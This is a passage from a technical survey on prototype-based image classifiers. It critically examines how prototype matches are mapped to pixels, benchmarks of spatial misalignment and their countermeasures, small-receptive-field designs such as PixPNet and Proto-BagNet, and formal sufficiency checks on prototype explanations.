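Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels from the prototypes' own source images in PRP's order. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the score fell below a fifth before 2 per cent of pixels were gone, but for ProtoTree this happened only at about 7 per cent. They take this as a sign that ProtoTree has a larger effective receptive field. The difference between the two models' score formulas could produce much of the same result. It can't explain why ProtoPNet with VGG-19 also needed about 7 per cent, so the backbone seems to make a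 difference.

The latent vector may also depend on much of the image outside the deleted 2 per cent, even when the deletion causes a drop to a fifth. If a match requires both an eye and a wing stripe, deleting the eye alone can greatly weaken the match.

Wolf and colleagues ran a deletion test on the prototypes' source images and measured the resulting increase in squared distance, where a larger increase is better. On all eight combinations of network and dataset, the increase was more than 1,000 times larger with their Shapley-based ranking than with upsampling. With a ResNeXt-50 network on birds, it was 3.72 with the Shapley-based ranking and 0.0004 with upsampling.

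A factor that large probably reflects more than a better location. Upsampling gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so deleting the highest-ranked ones makes a small dark spot. A Shapley ranking can select scattered pixels, and deleting those produces speckle, which may disturb a convolutional network far more. Results for deleting pixels in random order would help separate the two effects, but Wolf and colleagues give none.

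Deletion tests also favour attribution by design. Shapley values measure the effect of replacing pixels with a baseline value, and the gradient multiplied by a pixel's value estimates the effect of setting that pixel to zero. Both are close to what the test does. The relevance ordering test similarly favours receptive fields, so success on either test mainly suggests that the method does what it was designed to do. Upsampling consistently fails both kinds of test, which is stronger evidence against it because the tests have different biases.

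### Backgrounds that the network may not use

A poor mapping can make a sound model look biased. In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, upsampling places both regions in a ProtoTree comparison on tree branches, but the attribution methods show that the network was also using the bird.

To measure how often this happens, they used the outlines of the birds in CUB-200-2011. They took the 2 per cent of pixels that a mapping ranks highest and counted the region as background if less than 5 per cent of those pixels lay on the bird. Each cell gives the share of background regions among the prototypes, followed by the share among the matches in test photographs:

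| Model | Upsampling (%) | PRP (%) | SmoothGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 16.6 | 11.3 / 19.9 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1 / 8.8 | 1.4 / 8.0 | 0.9 / 6.1 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 51.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 8.7 / 14.5 |

Upsampling places over half of ProtoTree's matches on the background, while PRP places almost none there. A researcher who trusted the upsampled boxes might wrongly discard a third of the prototypes as background matches.

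The result doesn't prove that ProtoTree ignores the background, however. Two per cent of a photograph is about 1,000 pixels, and a region passes if 50 of them are on the bird, so the other 950 could all be on the background. The result also depends on the mapping method. For the same network, PRP places 0.5 per cent of matches on the background and SmoothGrad places 14.5 per cent. PRP did better in the deletion test for ProtoTree, which is a reason to prefer its figure. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, about a sixth of the matches remain on the background even with PRP, so the mapping is not always the cause.

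### Artefacts that upsampling hides

Upsampling can also make a biased model look sound. Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images of a five-class traffic sign dataset. The trained ProtoPNet recognised every stop sign with the square but only 6.5 per cent of those without it, so it had evidently learned to rely on the square. Yet none of the ten upsampled stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, and only two seemed to cover part of it.

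When Gautam and colleagues removed those two prototypes, accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6 per cent, as expected if the two had been responsible. But accuracy rose to 88.8 per cent after they retrained the last layer, so the remaining prototypes must also have carried information about the square. This doesn't show that each of them had learned it, because a retrained last layer can combine many weak signals, as it may have done in the experiment that explained birds with cars.

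More direct evidence comes from a second model, trained with the square on half of the stop signs. PRP maps showed all ten prototypes responding to the square, some only weakly. Using these maps, four of five clustering methods separated training images with the square from those without, with over 99 per cent accuracy. This supports PRP without relying on pixel deletion. Gautam and colleagues didn't try the same clustering with upsampled maps, so the experiment can't show how much PRP improves on them.

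PRP can also show that a single match depends on separate parts of an image. In one test photograph, the relevance of one prototype fell on both a yellow square and the letters "ST". Upsampling a single high score always produces one connected blob, so it could not have marked the two as separate regions.

### The same prototypes with different part scores

The choice of mapping also affects the consistency score, which measures whether prototypes stay on one body part. Carmichael and colleagues calculated it for the same PixPNet with both mappings. With VGG-16 at its fifth pooling layer, 69.5 per cent of prototypes were consistent under receptive-field mapping and 44.1 per cent under upsampling. The prototypes and their matches were identical, so only the placement of the 72-by-72-pixel box differed. With ResNet-50 cut off at its third stage, upsampling scored higher, with 53.5 per cent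 against 47.9 per cent.

Changing the mapping alone made a difference of 25 points, which is as large as many differences between models. Carmichael and colleagues also treat left and right parts as the same and don't penalise a prototype for missing a hidden part. Both choices are sensible, but they make the scores hard to compare with those of Huang and colleagues. A new model's higher consistency score may come from better prototypes or only from better-placed boxes.

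### An exact region or a fine one

Receptive-field mapping is the only one of these methods whose region is guaranteed to contain every pixel that can affect the latent position. With ResNet-50 at full depth, however, the explanation would show two whole photographs side by side without identifying any parts.

Attribution can pick out a beak or a watermark, but it brings back the post hoc estimation that ProtoPNet was meant to replace. A PRP map depends on rules for dividing up relevance that the network never uses, SmoothGrad depends on the amount of noise, and Shapley values depend on the baseline. The similarity score that these methods start from is still exact, so they estimate only the location of the match, not how much it counted towards the class. But the explanation "this part looks like that part" depends on that location, so the user has to trust the attribution method.

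Receptive fields and attribution maps can be used together. An attribution map that follows the network's connections can't assign relevance outside the receptive field, so a researcher can show the field as the outer limit and the attribution as an estimate within it. Upsampling provides neither a limit nor an estimate based on the weights. Its main advantage is that it produces a compact picture that is easy to compare with others, though people can easily read too much into it. Carmichael and colleagues instead restrict the backbone so that the exact region is small enough to compare by eye.

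## Influence from outside the displayed region, and ways to limit it

Pixels outside the box drawn around a bird's head may affect the prototype's score, even though the box suggests they had little influence. Researchers can test this by changing only those pixels and checking whether the score drops. If it does, they can retrain the network to depend less on the surroundings, or build one with a receptive field too small to include most of them.

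### Changing everything except the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this kind of dependence spatial misalignment. They define it as

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖,

where s(x) is a prototype's activation map for photograph x, and the maximum runs over all photographs x̄ that differ from x only outside the displayed region.

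This definition is too strict. If someone pastes a second bird into a corner of the photograph, the head prototype's score should rise in that corner. This changes the activation map, so Δ is above zero even if the network localises perfectly. Sacha and colleagues' test avoids this problem by checking whether changes outside the box can lower the prototype's highest score. If the winning latent vector depended only on pixels in the box, no such change could lower that score.

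The test has three steps:

1. Find the prototype with the highest score on the photograph, enlarge its activation map, and draw the smallest box that contains the top 10 per cent of values.
2. Search for a change outside the box that lowers this score. The method is projected gradient descent, which Hoffmann and colleagues used to match a head to a stomach. It takes 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, up to a total of 0.4.
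3. Run the altered photograph through the network and compare the results.

Four measures describe the difference:

- Location change compares the old box with the new one. It is 1 minus the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
- Activation change is the fall in the prototype's highest score, as a percentage of the original score.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other species that now score higher than the attacked prototype.
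- Accuracy change is the fall in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

If the top 10 per cent of pixels form a single round blob, the box around them is about 80 pixels wide and covers 13 per cent of the photograph. ProtoPNet's boxes are drawn around only the top 5 per cent. A smaller box leaves more pixels outside it to alter, so the strongest possible attack on a standard explanation would be at least as effective as one on the larger box.

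These are the results on CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs. The rows marked "retrained" show the variants that Sacha and colleagues chose as the best after adding their countermeasures:

| Model | Location change (%) | Fall in activation (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
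| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

An average location change of 24 per cent could mean that each 80-pixel box slid only 11 pixels sideways, about a third of a grid position. It could also mean that a quarter of the boxes moved to a different part of the photograph while the rest stayed put, which would be far more misleading.

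The fall in ProtoPNet's activation is easier to judge as a distance. If the sparrow's head from the earlier example lost 23.7 per cent of its score, the score would drop from 3.954 to about 3.02, and the squared distance would rise from 0.0195 to about 0.051. The average attack would therefore weaken the match, but the head would still be much closer to its own prototype than to the Brewer's sparrow prototype, which is at a squared distance of 0.31.

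### Training the network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues' main countermeasure is an alignment loss. The network processes each training photograph twice. After the first pass, the software picks a random prototype of the correct species and blanks out the parts of the photograph outside the top 10 per cent of that prototype's activation map. The loss is the difference between the activation maps from the two passes, so it penalises any effect of the blanked-out area on the map. The second pass lengthens training by about 40 per cent.

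The other countermeasure, masking augmentation, covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs. Each rectangle is between a tenth and a half as wide and as tall as the photograph.

With the two combined, ProtoPNet's activation falls by 1.7 per cent instead of 23.7 per cent, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs does not drop. Hoffmann and colleagues' adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although it had to protect against changes anywhere in the photograph.

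How well each countermeasure works depends on the data. On birds, masking alone reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's activation to 5.0 per cent. On cars, masking alone made almost no difference (28.3 per cent with it and 28.4 without), but combining it with a strong alignment loss reduced the fall to 1.3 per cent. TesNet did best on birds with masking alone. ProtoPool barely improved with any combination, and ProtoTree lost ten points of accuracy when Sacha and colleagues combined masking with the largest weight on the alignment loss.

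The alignment loss also has a design flaw, because it compares the two maps at every position, including those whose own pixels are now blank. Scores there can stay the same only if they ignore the local pixels or depend on the part of the photograph that is still visible. Depending on the visible part is a form of the long-range dependence that the loss is supposed to remove. The test results suggest that this does little harm to the winning match, but they don't show whether the rest of the activation map has become more trustworthy.

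### Poor localisation or a general weakness?

TesNet and ProtoPNet use the same backbone in this test, so their latent vectors have identical receptive fields, which cover the whole photograph. Yet TesNet's activation falls by 3.4 per cent and ProtoPNet's by 23.7 per cent, so the test must measure something besides receptive field size.

To find out why TesNet is robust, Sacha and colleagues trained it without the two loss terms that distinguish it from ProtoPNet. Its activation then fell by only 1.6 per cent, so the extra losses can't be the reason. The researchers suggest that the reason is TesNet's similarity function, which is a dot product instead of a Euclidean distance.

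This could mean that TesNet's latent vectors depend less on the surroundings, or only that its score is less sensitive to the same change in those vectors. Suppose an attack shifts every entry of a 128-entry latent vector by 0.01 in the most damaging direction. The sparrow's score of 3.954 in ProtoPNet would drop to about 2.81, a fall of 29 per cent. The goldfinch wing's score of 5.792 in TesNet would drop by at most 0.11, or 2 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the two networks may scale their latent vectors differently, but it shows that activation change is a poor basis for comparing models with different score formulas.

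Location and rank depend mainly on the order of the scores, so they are fairer measures than activation. TesNet does better on both, with a location change a third lower than ProtoPNet's and a rank change of 2.9 compared with 13.5. Part of TesNet's advantage is therefore real, but the sevenfold difference in activation probably overstates it.

Small, coordinated changes to an image can mislead most neural networks, and the test may partly measure this general weakness. With an 80-pixel box, about seven times as many pixels lie outside as inside. If the average outside pixel had a seventh of the influence of a pixel in the box, an attack on the outside would have about as much effect as an equally strong attack on the box. So a score can depend much more on each pixel of the head than on each background pixel, and still fall when an attack changes thousands of background pixels in ways that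 each lower it slightly. An ordinary change of background is very unlikely to combine so many small effects in the same direction.

The loss of accuracy also suggests that the attack changes the scores of prototypes other than the one it targets, out of 2,000. In the earlier woodpecker example, a fall of 23.7 per cent in the head's score would reduce the correct species' lead from 15.85 points by only 1.8. Some photographs have much smaller leads, but a drop of 8.2 percentage points in accuracy is hard to explain by a change in one prototype's score. ProtoTree loses the most accuracy of the four models, 12.1 points, although its activation falls by only 6.5 per cent.

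Some evidence suggests that the receptive field matters. ProtoPNet's activation falls by 23.7 per cent with ResNet-34 but by only 7.0 per cent with VGG-16, and Sacha and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to VGG-16's narrower receptive field. But a central position in VGG-16 can still depend on about 90 per cent of the photograph, and the two backbones differ in other ways. TesNet loses slightly more accuracy with VGG-16 (6.7 points) than with ResNet-34 (5.8 points).

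Two controls would help to distinguish the explanations. Researchers could attack an equal number of pixels inside the box to see how fragile the score is in general. They could also replace the background with one from another photograph, a large change that isn't designed to lower the score. If the score stayed high with a new background and fell only under attack, the box would be a reasonable guide for ordinary photographs. The current test shows that pixels outside the box can affect a match, but it doesn't measure how much the pixels inside it contribute to a typical match.

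### A smaller receptive field

Training can reduce the influence of distant pixels, but only the architecture can rule it out. Carmichael and colleagues therefore looked for backbones whose receptive field falls in what they call the "Goldilocks" zone, small enough to isolate a part of an object but large enough for the model to classify well.

To find it, they cut standard networks off at various layers and trained them on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then compared accuracy with the mean receptive field and looked for networks that no other candidate beat on both. Several of these became backbones for PixPNet, which they trained on uncropped bird photographs. For comparison, they also tried cut-off ResNets:

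| Backbone and last layer used | Mean receptive field (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3 | 72.9 |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-18, second stage | 15.4 | 57.2 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8 | 77.1 |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5 | 78.1 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 |
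| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8 | 76.6 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100 | 81.8 |

Within the VGG family, accuracy rises steadily with the receptive field. Reducing the receptive field from 52.5 to 9.7 per cent lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, a loss many users might accept for a much more specific explanation.

The shortened networks differ in more than their receptive fields. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 have almost the same mean receptive field, about 15 per cent, at the layers where they are cut off, but their accuracies are 19 points apart. At those layers ResNet-18 has 128 numbers per position and VGG-16 has 512, which may explain part of the gap. The accuracy lost with a small field thus depends heavily on how the designer shrinks it, and a network built for the purpose might do better than a shortened standard one.

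Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only model of its kind that truly localises to object parts. This claim is reasonable for the version with a mean receptive field of 9.7 per cent, whose full field is a square of 76 pixels. Even this square may contain an entire small bird, since the photographs are uncropped. The claim doesn't fit the most accurate version, which has a mean receptive field of 100 per cent, the same fault they find in earlier models.

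Comparisons with other models are somewhat unfair to PixPNet. Many of their published accuracies come from photographs cropped to the bird. Carmichael and colleagues also found that the original ProtoPNet code used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and that the code for its successors had no separate validation set either. This tends to inflate the results. PixPNet used separate photographs for tuning.

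A smaller receptive field improves some measures of the explanations and worsens others. The VGG-13 version, with a field of 9.7 per cent, has a higher share of consistent prototypes than the VGG-19 version, with a field of 70.4 per cent (66.9 against 47.6 per cent), but it is less stable under random noise (45.0 against 64.2). Carmichael and colleagues call the decrease in stability marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 19 points. Stability may fall because a latent vector computed from fewer pixels averages out less of the noise.

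### Patches of 33 pixels

BagNets, introduced by Brendel and Bethge in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), take the restriction much further. A BagNet computes its evidence from small patches and combines it only at the end, so no feature can depend on two distant parts of an image. Using windows one position wide in most layers can keep the receptive field this small.

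Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) combined a BagNet with a prototype layer in *This actually looks like that*. Their Proto-BagNet has a receptive field of 33 by 33 pixels. They trained it to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of 496 by 496 pixels. Each latent vector can thus depend on at most about 0.4 per cent of a scan.

The test set contained 248 scans with drusen and 250 without:

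| Model | Accuracy (%) | Share of drusen scans detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| BagNet | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8 | 94.0 |

The difference between these results matters in medicine, although Djoumessi and colleagues consider them comparable. Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, and ProtoPNet missed one. The small receptive field is probably not the main cause, because the BagNet without prototypes missed only six. Djoumessi and colleagues report that some of their changes to the prototype layer and the loss make explanations clearer but reduce accuracy.

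In return, Proto-BagNet's explanations are much more specific than those of ProtoPNet, whose prototypes covered almost the entire retina. An ophthalmologist who saw Proto-BagNet's five disease prototypes without context recognised a type of drusen in each. On 40 scans in which she had marked the drusen, 84 per cent of the patches that the model matched to these prototypes contained drusen.

Djoumessi and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the image affects the prediction. Proto-BagNet averages each prototype's five best matches, so they masked everything except those patches and classified the scans again. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates the two groups, changed from 0.9918 to 0.9916. Proto-BagNet's architecture, unlike ProtoPNet's, nearly guarantees this result. The latent vectors of the visible patches stay the same, so masking can change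 the prediction only by creating better matches elsewhere, which the test confirmed is rare.

A small receptive field is of little use if the software still draws boxes by ProtoPNet's rule. When Djoumessi and colleagues applied that rule to Proto-BagNet, the box enclosed the whole retina because the drusen were scattered across it. Users need to see the individual 33-pixel patches instead.

Drusen suit this method because they are small enough to fit in a patch. Djoumessi and colleagues consider drusen detection a solved task in terms of accuracy. They expect the right patch size to vary with the task and the resolution. In a cropped bird photograph, a 33-pixel patch might cover an eye but not the pattern of a wing. PixPNet's results also suggest that bird classification needs more context.

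### Prototype models on vision transformers

Vision transformers can't limit the receptive field in the same way, because self-attention lets every token draw on the whole image from the first layer. Prototype models that use vision transformers need some other justification for treating a token as a description of its own patch.

In *ProtoPFormer*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) rely on Raghu and colleagues' finding that a transformer's tokens remain similar to the patches at their own positions. But when Xue and colleagues built ProtoPNet on a transformer, its prototypes often responded to the background, and their high scores were scattered over the image. They call this "prototype distraction".

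ProtoPFormer has two remedies. The first follows attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token, an extra token that collects information from the whole image. For birds it keeps the 81 highest-ranked of the 196 patch tokens and discards the rest as background. The second is a loss based on a Gaussian fitted to each prototype's activation map. It penalises a wide spread and pushes the centres of different prototypes apart.

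Both remedies make the activation maps look better, but neither makes the tokens local. The software discards the background tokens only before the last layer, after earlier layers have mixed information from those tokens into the remaining ones. The Gaussian loss controls where the high scores lie, so a map with one compact peak on the bird's head satisfies it even if the token at that peak depends on the branch behind the bird.

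In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue that ProtoViT can outline the matching patches exactly, without enlarging an activation map, because each token corresponds to one image patch. This avoids upsampling errors and shows which token matched, but that token may still contain information from other parts of the image.

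In ProtoViT they partly do so by design. Before comparing a token with a prototype, the model subtracts the class token from it:

latent vector at position i = token i − class token.

The class token summarises the whole image, so a background change that altered it would shift all the latent vectors, even if every patch token were perfectly local. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially without the class token, so the model benefits from this global information.

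The ProtoViT paper acknowledges that attention blends information from all patches, and it tests the model with Sacha and colleagues' benchmark. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) later used the same benchmark to test InfoDisent and their own model, ProtoQuant. Both models leave a pretrained backbone unchanged and train only the parts that follow it. ProtoQuant's prototypes form a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned without class labels.

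| Model | Location change (%) | Fall in activation (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.3 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 86.2 |

Both papers reprint the earlier results for comparison, but most of ProtoTree's row in their tables repeats ProtoPNet's figures.

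Ma and colleagues conclude that ProtoViT is at least as robust as convolutional prototype models, which have the same problem because their receptive fields also cover the image. This is broadly right, although TesNet's location change of 16.0 per cent is lower than ProtoViT's. But being no worse than ProtoPNet is a modest standard for localisation. The comparison also depends on the size of the protected region, and four of ProtoViT's patches cover only 2 per cent of a photograph, far less than the boxes in the original test.

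ProtoQuant's results show how much the score formula matters. Its activation hardly changes, yet its boxes shift about as much as ProtoViT's. Like PIP-Net, the model applies a softmax across the prototypes at each position, and a share close to 1 changes little even when the scores behind it change considerably. With two prototypes, cutting the higher-scoring one's lead before the softmax from 10 to 6 lowers its share only from 99.995 to 99.75 per cent. Janusz and colleagues attribute the shifting boxes to inaccurate methods of visualising activations.

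InfoDisent shows the opposite pattern. The attacked prototype keeps its activation score and location, but other prototypes now score higher, and accuracy falls by 16.5 points. Judged only by location and activation, InfoDisent would be the best-localised model in the table, but changes outside the box reduce its accuracy more than any other model's.

Janusz and colleagues attribute ProtoQuant's smaller fall in activation on the transformer to global attention, which they consider more stable than the local receptive fields of convolutional networks. If they are right, a backbone can do well on this measure because it is robust to small changes, even if its latent vectors draw on the whole image.

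More natural changes would be better evidence. Janusz and colleagues also evaluated ProtoQuant on FunnyBirds, the dataset of artificial birds in which researchers can remove or alter one body part at a time. ProtoQuant scored 0.73 overall, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. But the score combines five criteria, and only one of them is whether the background affects the result. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* uses consistency, stability and distinctiveness to assess its prototypes on a DINOv2 transformer. Without its step for extracting the foreground, consistency was only 28.4 per cent. However, consistency depends only on the locations of the matches, not on which pixels produced them.

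Restricting attention could also limit this influence. *Beyond Human-prompting* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, uses a mask that lets each token attend only to its nearest neighbours, but it also keeps the original global attention, so it doesn't strictly limit what a token can depend on. To guarantee small receptive fields, a prototype model would need such a mask in every layer, and it could have only a few layers. If each token attended to the 3 by 3 block around it, the receptive field would grow by two tokens per layer. After 12 layers it would be 25 tokens wide, which is wider than a 14 by 14 grid.

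## What an explanation establishes when one assumption fails

None of these remedies ensures that a trained model satisfies both assumptions, so users often have to read an explanation without knowing whether the assumptions hold. What users can still conclude from the explanation depends on which assumption has failed.

### One sparrow, four cases

Suppose a ProtoPNet classifies a photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow. It shows a box around the bird's head beside a box around a head in a training photograph, with a similarity score of 3.954. A user might sum this up as "it's a clay-coloured sparrow because this head looks like that head". Her sentence combines several claims:

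| Claim | Both assumptions hold | Only similarity fails | Only localisation fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is 3.954 and, multiplied by its weight, counts towards the species | True | True | True | True |
| The prototype comes from this training photograph | True | True | True | True |
| The score depends mainly on the two heads | Supported | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
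| What the network matched looks alike to people | Supported | Unsupported | Supported, but perhaps for regions outside the boxes | Unsupported |

The top two rows follow from the network's design, provided that training includes projection. The other two need evidence.

If both assumptions hold, the user can conclude that the network detected a visible likeness between two heads and that this likeness raised the species' score. She still doesn't know whether colour or pattern produced the match, or how much the other 1,999 prototypes contributed. Rudin and colleagues use the same sparrow in their survey and add "the network thinks that" before the claim that the heads look alike. The hedge is apt because the network computes only a distance.

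If only similarity fails, the pixels of the two heads did produce the match, but for a reason that people can't see or wouldn't call a likeness, such as compression artefacts. The user knows where to look, and a developer could alter the head to find out what matters, but neither can predict from the pictures which other heads will match. If the two heads look different, the user has reason to doubt the explanation, but if they happen to look alike, she will wrongly attribute the match to their markings.

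When only localisation fails, it is unclear which image patches the similarity assumption should compare. It is most sensible to take the assumption to mean that the regions that determined the two latent vectors look alike, wherever they are. For example, the network may have matched the streaked breasts of two birds while the boxes mark their heads. In a real case, Gautam and colleagues added yellow squares to stop signs. The squares look alike and the network relied on them, but the upsampled boxes barely showed them. A better pixel-space mapping repairs the explanation without retraining if the software has only misplaced a box, but no small box is correct if the latent vector draws on most of the photograph.

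If both assumptions fail, the user can conclude only that some numbers computed from the photograph being classified are close to numbers computed from a training photograph, and that this closeness raised the score for the species. An ordinary ResNet offers almost as much, since its last layer also multiplies features by weights and adds up the results. ProtoPNet's remaining advantage is that each feature can be traced to a training photograph.

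### How a wrong box distorts judgements of likeness

A user can't see which of the four cases applies, because she judges whether the contents of two boxes look alike, and that depends on both assumptions. If the network matched two wings but one box lies on a twig, the match looks wrong even though it is sound. A bad match can also look convincing, as when the network matched a leaf with a head but both boxes happen to lie on heads. Users can easily make this second error with cropped bird photographs, because a box almost anywhere near the middle will contain plumage of the right species.

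The acceptance rate in a user study depends on both assumptions, as an invented example shows. Suppose people accept every sound match and reject every unsound one when the boxes are right, but accept one match in five when a box is wrong. If 80 per cent of matches are sound and 60 per cent have correct boxes, people accept 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent. If only 60 per cent are sound but 90 per cent have correct boxes, they accept 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is also 56 per cent. The acceptance rate of about 40 per cent that Davoodi and colleagues found for ProtoPNet therefore reflects both the soundness of the matches and the accuracy of the boxes.

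The two experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues depend on localisation to different degrees. In the head-on-stomach experiment, the success rate counts positions in the feature map, so it doesn't depend on the boxes, but calling the new position "the stomach" does. The JPEG experiment is the cleaner test in this respect because it compares a photograph with a compressed copy of itself. Every region looks nearly the same in both versions, so a large fall in the score counts against the similarity assumption whichever region produced the score.

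To separate the assumptions, researchers could first test localisation by altering the pixels outside the boxes, which requires no human judges. They could then ask people to judge only the matches whose scores stay high.

### Do the listed prototypes settle the decision?

Even a sound match may not explain the classification. In the woodpecker example, the three prototypes in the figure supplied only about half of the class's total score. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask how much an explanation must list to rule out every other class.

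Their answer adapts a method from logic-based research on explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that is sufficient for the conclusion. Earlier work used pixel values as the facts, which makes the explanations hard to read and, for large networks, very expensive to compute. Soria and colleagues use facts about the latent representation instead. For a photograph that the network assigns to class c, a set of latent facts E is an abductive latent explanation if

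for every image x, whenever E is true of x, the network assigns x to c.

Their small example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The names are only for the reader's convenience, since the network has no labels for its prototypes:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
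| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points and the royal penguin 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts royal penguin. An explanation that lists only the top prototype contains just two facts: the royal beak scores 8, and no other prototype scores more than 8. Suppose that in another picture the emperor beak scores 6 and the emperor neck patch 7, with the other scores unchanged. Both facts are still true, but the emperor penguin now wins by 137 points to 115, so the short explanation is compatible with either class.

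Adding the next prototype, the neck patch with a score of 3, is enough to settle this case, because the other three prototypes can then score at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the black back score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. The emperor penguin then gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and the royal penguin gets 15 + 80 = 95. The neck patch is a feature of the losing class, and adding it helps mainly by limiting what the unlisted prototypes can score.

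The algorithm for real networks works in the same way. It adds prototypes in order of their scores and, after each one, checks the worst case against every rival class. It stops when the predicted class wins every time. These are the average lengths of the resulting lists, for networks with ten prototypes per class at the start of training:

| Images | Initial prototypes | List for correct predictions | List for wrong predictions |
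|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations, which list about ten prototypes, are misleading, but their averages don't quite show this. The mean list length for correctly classified cars is 12.3, so most individual lists could be shorter than ten. The worst case may also never occur in a real image, because it requires all the prototypes that favour a rival class to score as high as permitted while the unlisted prototypes that favour the predicted class score zero. A list that passes the check guarantees the class, but a shorter list that fails might still be sufficient for every possible image. The reported lengths are therefore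 upper limits on the number of prototypes needed. For birds, though, the gap between 10 and 217 is too large to dismiss easily.

If the ten highest scores all belonged to the predicted species, the explanation would need only those ten under ProtoPNet's initial weights, because no other species' ten prototypes could have a larger total. A list of 200 means that some of the predicted species' prototypes rank below many prototypes of other species, or that retraining the last layer has given some prototypes unusual weights.

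### Using the geometry of latent space

Soria and colleagues also build explanations from individual distances between latent vectors and prototypes. Knowing one distance limits others through the triangle inequality. In the sparrow example, the winning latent vector is about 0.14 from the head prototype. If another prototype is 1.0 from the head prototype, it must be between 0.86 and 1.14 from the latent vector, so its similarity score for that vector is between about 0.57 and 0.85.

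A second known distance further narrows where the latent vector can be, because the vector must lie where two spheres meet. If the spheres have radii of 3 and 4 and their centres are 5 apart, a smaller sphere of radius 2.4 encloses the intersection. Once the algorithm has found enough distances to guarantee the class, it tries removing them one at a time and keeps only those needed for the guarantee.

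With the triangle inequality, correct predictions on small pictures such as the handwritten digits need shorter explanations than the lists of top prototypes (6.2 distances on average, compared with 8.8 prototypes). Explanations are longer for the flower, pet, car and bird photographs, partly because a prototype's final score is its highest over all positions, so the algorithm has to limit the score at every position. For a sample of bird photographs, correct predictions needed 671 distances on average, while wrong ones needed all 98,000, one for each combination of position and prototype. An explanation that long isn't useful to a reader, but its length could serve as a warning that the prediction is doubtful.

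In 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method beyond Euclidean distance in *Beyond L2*. For cosine similarity they replace spheres with caps on the surface of a sphere. For PIP-Net they use the fact that the shares at each position add up to 1, so if the listed prototypes account for 0.95 of a patch, no other prototype can have more than 0.05 there. These are the average list lengths on birds when the algorithm adds prototypes in order of score:

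| Model | Prototypes needed | Share of all prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 16 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 4.7 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 30.5 |
| TesNet | 58 | 2.9 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 2.3 |

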